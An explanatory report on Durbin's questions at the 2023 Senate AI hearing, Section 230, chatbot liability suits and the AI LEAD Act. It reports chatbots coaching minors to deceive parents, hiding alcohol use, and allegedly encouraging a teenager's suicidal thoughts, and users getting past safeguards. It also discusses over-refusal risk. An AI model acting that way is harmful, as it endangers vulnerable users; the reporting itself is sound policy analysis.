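Durbin concluded that Congress should settle early who is liable when AI causes harm. He thought the government had shielded online platforms from lawsuits while they were new, and that children had suffered as a result. In 2025 he and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies over defective products. The bill has not left committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

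### The "breathing space" argument

Durbin recalled that the government had been inclined to stay out of the way of online platforms, to "give them some breathing space and see what happens". He said he was not sure he was happy with the outcome, and Altman replied, "Me, either." Durbin then listed harms that his committee had heard about, including child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales. "I don't want to repeat that mistake again," he said, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. He understood the companies to be suggesting the opposite approach, with Congress setting liability standards at the start.

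Durbin's main example was Section 230. He took Blumenthal's earlier mention of it for his own, and he misdescribed the law, saying that Congress had absolved the industry from liability "for a period of time as it came into being". The statute has no end date, and it protects Facebook today on the same terms as it protected a start-up in 1996.

Durbin may have been describing what Congress had in mind when the industry was small. But Section 230 does not expire by itself, as a temporary shield would, so Congress has to pass a law to remove it. In December 2025, Durbin and Graham introduced a bill to repeal it with two years' notice.

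Graham made the hearing's clearest case for blaming the immunity. In his example, a mother tells a company three times that people are using its app to bully her child. The company promised in its terms of use to prevent bullying, but it ignores her. The child kills herself, and the mother cannot sue the company.

Section 230 explains less about the other harms on Durbin's list. It has never blocked federal criminal prosecutions, and people who sell drugs or exploit children online break the law whether or not the platform is liable. European countries have had many of the same problems, even though they give platforms a weaker immunity that a company can lose by ignoring illegal content it knows about. The American immunity probably made companies slower to respond, but removing it alone would not have prevented the harms.

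### The child-safety bills

Durbin was already trying to undo part of the mistake. Two of the four bills he had praised in his opening statement would have narrowed the platforms' immunity. His own STOP CSAM Act would have let victims of child sexual abuse sue companies that helped spread images of it, and the EARN IT Act would have exposed companies to claims under state law over such images. Of the other two, the SHIELD Act would have made it a federal crime to share intimate images without consent, and the Project Safe Childhood Act would have updated a Justice Department programme against online exploitation.

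None of the four became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. The committee unanimously approved the STOP CSAM Act again in 2025, but the full Senate had still not voted on it that September, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

Congress did pass two related laws. The REPORT Act of 2024 requires online services to report child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 bans publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent, which was much of the SHIELD Act's purpose. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the only enacted law in the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by the law firm Steptoe. Neither law amended Section 230, so even unanimous votes in Durbin's committee did not get Congress to change the immunity.

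### What did Altman say about immunity?

Durbin said Altman had agreed with Kara Swisher on her podcast that Section 230 does not cover generative AI and that developers should not have full immunity. He asked what the country had learned from Section 230 that applied to AI.

The podcast On with Kara Swisher released the episode *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4 & the A.I. Arms Race* on 23 March 2023. Swisher brought up reports that Snapchat's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, had told a supposed 15-year-old how to hide the smell of alcohol. She asked who would be liable if a teenager followed such advice, and said that Section 230 did not seem to cover generative AI.

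Altman answered that "we will need a new law" and rejected full immunity, but he said he understood the case for limiting liability so that companies could experiment. He thought liability for an altered model would have to fall on "the last person that touches it", according to the transcript of On with Kara Swisher. Durbin's summary was therefore fair about full immunity but left out the protection Altman still wanted.

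Altman was less definite at the hearing. He told Durbin that he did not yet know the right answer and that a very new technology needed "a new framework". He said responsibility lay with companies like his, but also with users and the businesses in between. When Graham asked whether OpenAI was claiming any legal protection like Section 230, Altman said, "No, I don't think we're saying anything like that."

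### Is a chatbot like a social network?

Altman objected to the comparison later in the hearing. Amy Klobuchar had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place, and the tweet directed voters to an invented address. Altman told her that it was tempting to think of social media, "but this is not social media". He called ChatGPT a "single-player experience", in which one person drafts something with the tool, can check or change it, and then needs a social network or another channel to spread it.

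This is a good point about election rumours, which do little damage until many people see them, but it is much weaker for the harms that worried Durbin most. A chatbot can give a child dangerous advice in a private conversation, and nobody else may see it in time to step in.

Marcus instead told Graham there was "a fundamental distinction between reproducing content and generating content", which made a chatbot's maker look more responsible than a social network. Section 230 covers only information that somebody else provided, and a person or company even partly responsible for creating information counts as a provider of it. A chatbot's maker seems to fit that description because the chatbot writes the answer. The counterargument is that the chatbot is only a tool, since it responds to a user's request and learned from other people's writing.

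Lawyers disagreed in 2023 about whether Section 230 covered generative AI. In *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, Perault (2023) expected generative AI products not to get the protection earlier services had. On the podcast *Generative AI, Section 230 and Liability*, Hendrix (2023) heard differing views from three experts. Marcus warned the senators that nobody really knew whether the provision applied. Hawley answered that Congress could easily say it didn't, and the next month he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to do so. That December, Cruz blocked an attempt to pass the bill without a recorded vote.

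This uncertainty also limits Durbin's analogy. Congress gave the platforms immunity by statute but had passed no such law for AI. If Marcus's distinction holds up in court, Congress could avoid repeating the 1996 mistake by not granting a new immunity. A clear statute would still help people who cannot afford years of litigation over which rules apply.

### What have courts held since?

Two days after the hearing, the Supreme Court declined to rule on the scope of Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. In 2024 a federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations, because they were the company's own expression rather than its users'. That reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to a chatbot's answers.

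Two early rulings on chatbots did not decide whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a radio host's suit over false statements by ChatGPT under ordinary defamation law. The same month, a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia proceed with most of her suit against Character.AI, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used heavily before he killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design and declined at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. Character.AI had not relied on Section 230, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

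Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming protection under Section 230, but the company has since done so. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, and in its reply that November the company argued that Section 230 barred their claims. Companies often plead every defence they can think of, so the filing does not show that OpenAI expects this one to succeed.

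### The written question about children

After the hearing, Durbin asked all three witnesses whether companies could deploy AI without worsening children's mental health. He cited Emma Lembke, a young campaigner who had told his committee that her health suffered as her screen time grew. He added that children's daily time on social media had risen by almost 60% between 2015 and 2021, to nearly three hours, and that by 2021 about 42% of teenagers reported persistent sadness or hopelessness. These figures show social media use and teenage distress rising together, but not that one caused the other, and the 42% figure dates from the pandemic.

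OpenAI answered that it did not sell ads, build profiles of users or try to maximise the time they spent with its products. "Our focus is on making our services useful, not addictive," Altman wrote. He said the company screened out children under 13, required parental consent for older teenagers, and trained its models to refuse to produce suicidal or self-harm content.

Montgomery repeated her view that rules should target the companies that deploy AI to the public and added that a federal privacy law would also protect children.

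Marcus was the most pessimistic. He wrote that he did not "immediately see a way to guarantee their safety", and described a chatbot that had coached a supposed 13-year-old on deceiving her parents so that she could travel with a 31-year-old man. He did not see how current technology could fully prevent such answers, short of keeping children below a certain age away from chatbots, which he thought worth considering.

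The Raines' lawsuit challenges OpenAI's answer on almost every point. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family, and that OpenAI designed it to make users emotionally dependent. OpenAI denies it caused his death. It says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its rules by getting around its safeguards. But on the day of the lawsuit, the company acknowledged that those safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a weakness it had not mentioned when it described the training in 2023.

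The allegations do not prove that Altman's answer was false when he gave it, because a company can build a product that some people use for hours without trying to maximise screen time. Part of Altman's answer is now out of date, since OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. Marcus's answer has held up better. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which is close to the restriction he had suggested.

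### The written question about liability

Durbin also asked Altman which features mattered most in the new framework he had called for, and asked the other two witnesses whether they agreed that AI needed one.

Altman wanted AI services, the businesses that build on them and users to share responsibility for "the choices that they each control". A court might ask whether the developer had set clear rules and built reasonable safeguards, and whether the user had ignored the rules or worked around the safeguards. He wrote that strict liability rules could lead companies to censor their products heavily, but that lax ones could let a company profit at society's expense.

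Montgomery saw no need for a new framework. IBM trusted the common law, the rules judges develop case by case, to handle most of the questions. She also opposed extending Section 230 to AI, though IBM's resistance to a private right of action would have left fewer people able to sue.

Marcus agreed with Altman that AI needed a new framework, but he wanted companies to answer for harm they caused indirectly, such as when people used their tools to mass-produce misinformation. He proposed licensing AI systems and putting a hidden watermark in their output so that investigators could trace a harm to its source.

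### "Why don't we just let people sue you?"

At the hearing, it was Hawley who raised the idea behind Durbin's later bill. He doubted that a new agency would stay independent and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He proposed a federal right of action that would let anybody harmed by generative AI sue the company, alone or as part of a class.

Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people could already sue. He thought other laws probably covered such harms, but agreed that clearer ones would be good. Marcus said the plan would make a lot of lawyers wealthy and work too slowly, because litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley asked if he thought it would be slower than Congress. "Yes, I do, in some ways," Marcus said, though he did not want to rule lawsuits out. Hawley replied that the threat of a suit was powerful in itself, and asked how IBM would like to face one for $100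 billion.

Hawley's argument has held up better so far. Garcia's case took about 15 months from filing to settlement, and in that time Congress passed no law on AI companies' liability. But a settlement sets no precedent, and the main weakness of relying on lawsuits is that they come after the harm, as Garcia's came after her son's death.

On 16 September 2025, a subcommittee that Hawley chaired heard from three parents whose children had come to harm after using chatbots. Two of them, Garcia and Matthew Raine, had lost their sons. Durbin previewed the AI LEAD Act at that hearing, and he and Hawley introduced it on 29 September. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement, Hawley pointed out that parents can sue a toy maker whose faulty product hurts their child, and asked why AI should be "treated any differently". Neither senator mentioned the 2023 hearing in the announcement, so a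 direct link between that hearing and the bill would be a guess. Encode AI, an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, repeated the social media analogy in a statement that called Section 230 "a critical mistake".

### How would the AI LEAD Act work?

The U.S. Senate bill *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025) would treat an AI system as a product. A developer could be liable on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. A person who sued over the design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The fourth ground is strict liability, so the developer would have to pay even if it took "all possible care".

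Developers would not have to warn users about obvious risks, but courts would presume that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18. Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue. States could keep stronger protections, whereas IBM had asked for federal law to override state law.

A foreign developer would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before offering its system there. This requirement partly addresses Durbin's worry in 2023 about AI from abroad, though a criminal group would be very unlikely to comply.

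The bill divides responsibility differently from Altman's written answer, with developers carrying most of it. A deployer (a business or person that uses or operates the system) would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. It could also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The rule on modification resembles Altman's remark about the last person to touch a model, except that the original developer would escape strict liability only if the modification was the sole cause of the harm.

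Altman's approach and the bill differ most in how they treat users who break the rules. Suppose a teenager gets past an age check and comes to harm. Altman's approach would count the broken rule against the teenager. The bill would hold the developer responsible for a dangerous defect even if someone misused the product, as long as the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. Altman had told Ossoff at the hearing that people get around such safeguards "all the time", so it would be hard to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. The bill would also stop companies from using their terms and conditions to limit their liability unreasonably.

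### The case against the bill

The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's summary, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, warns that this could raise concerns about due process and fairness. A developer cannot go back and redesign a product to meet a standard that did not exist when it released it.

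The definition of an AI system is also very broad. According to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (Senate Judiciary Committee), it includes any software that helps to make predictions or recommendations using "algorithmic or computational methods". That could include a weather app or a simple credit score. Strict liability could also be a heavy burden for small developers who give their models away and cannot control how others use them.

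Another concern is the censorship Altman warned about. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide at all may protect its maker in court but fail a person who needs to talk. The requirement to show a reasonable alternative design gives developers some protection, but a cautious company might still block more than the law required. Under its own terms, the bill does not implicate expressive speech, but courts would decide whether that is true. The bill also doesn't address Section 230, so a company could presumably still raise the defence that OpenAI raised against the Raines.

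### What happens to it now?

The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day Durbin introduced it, and BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* lists no later action. Welch and Angus King, a Maine independent, became cosponsors in March 2026, according to PRIA's *AI LEAD Act*. FYI's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* lists four cosponsors, including a second Republican.

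A bill that has not passed expires at the end of the Congress in which it was introduced. The current Congress and Durbin's term both end on 3 January 2027, so another senator would have to reintroduce the bill. Hawley, Welch or King could do so, since their terms all run past that date.

Lawmakers have already made other liability proposals. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported. In the House, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties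 to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
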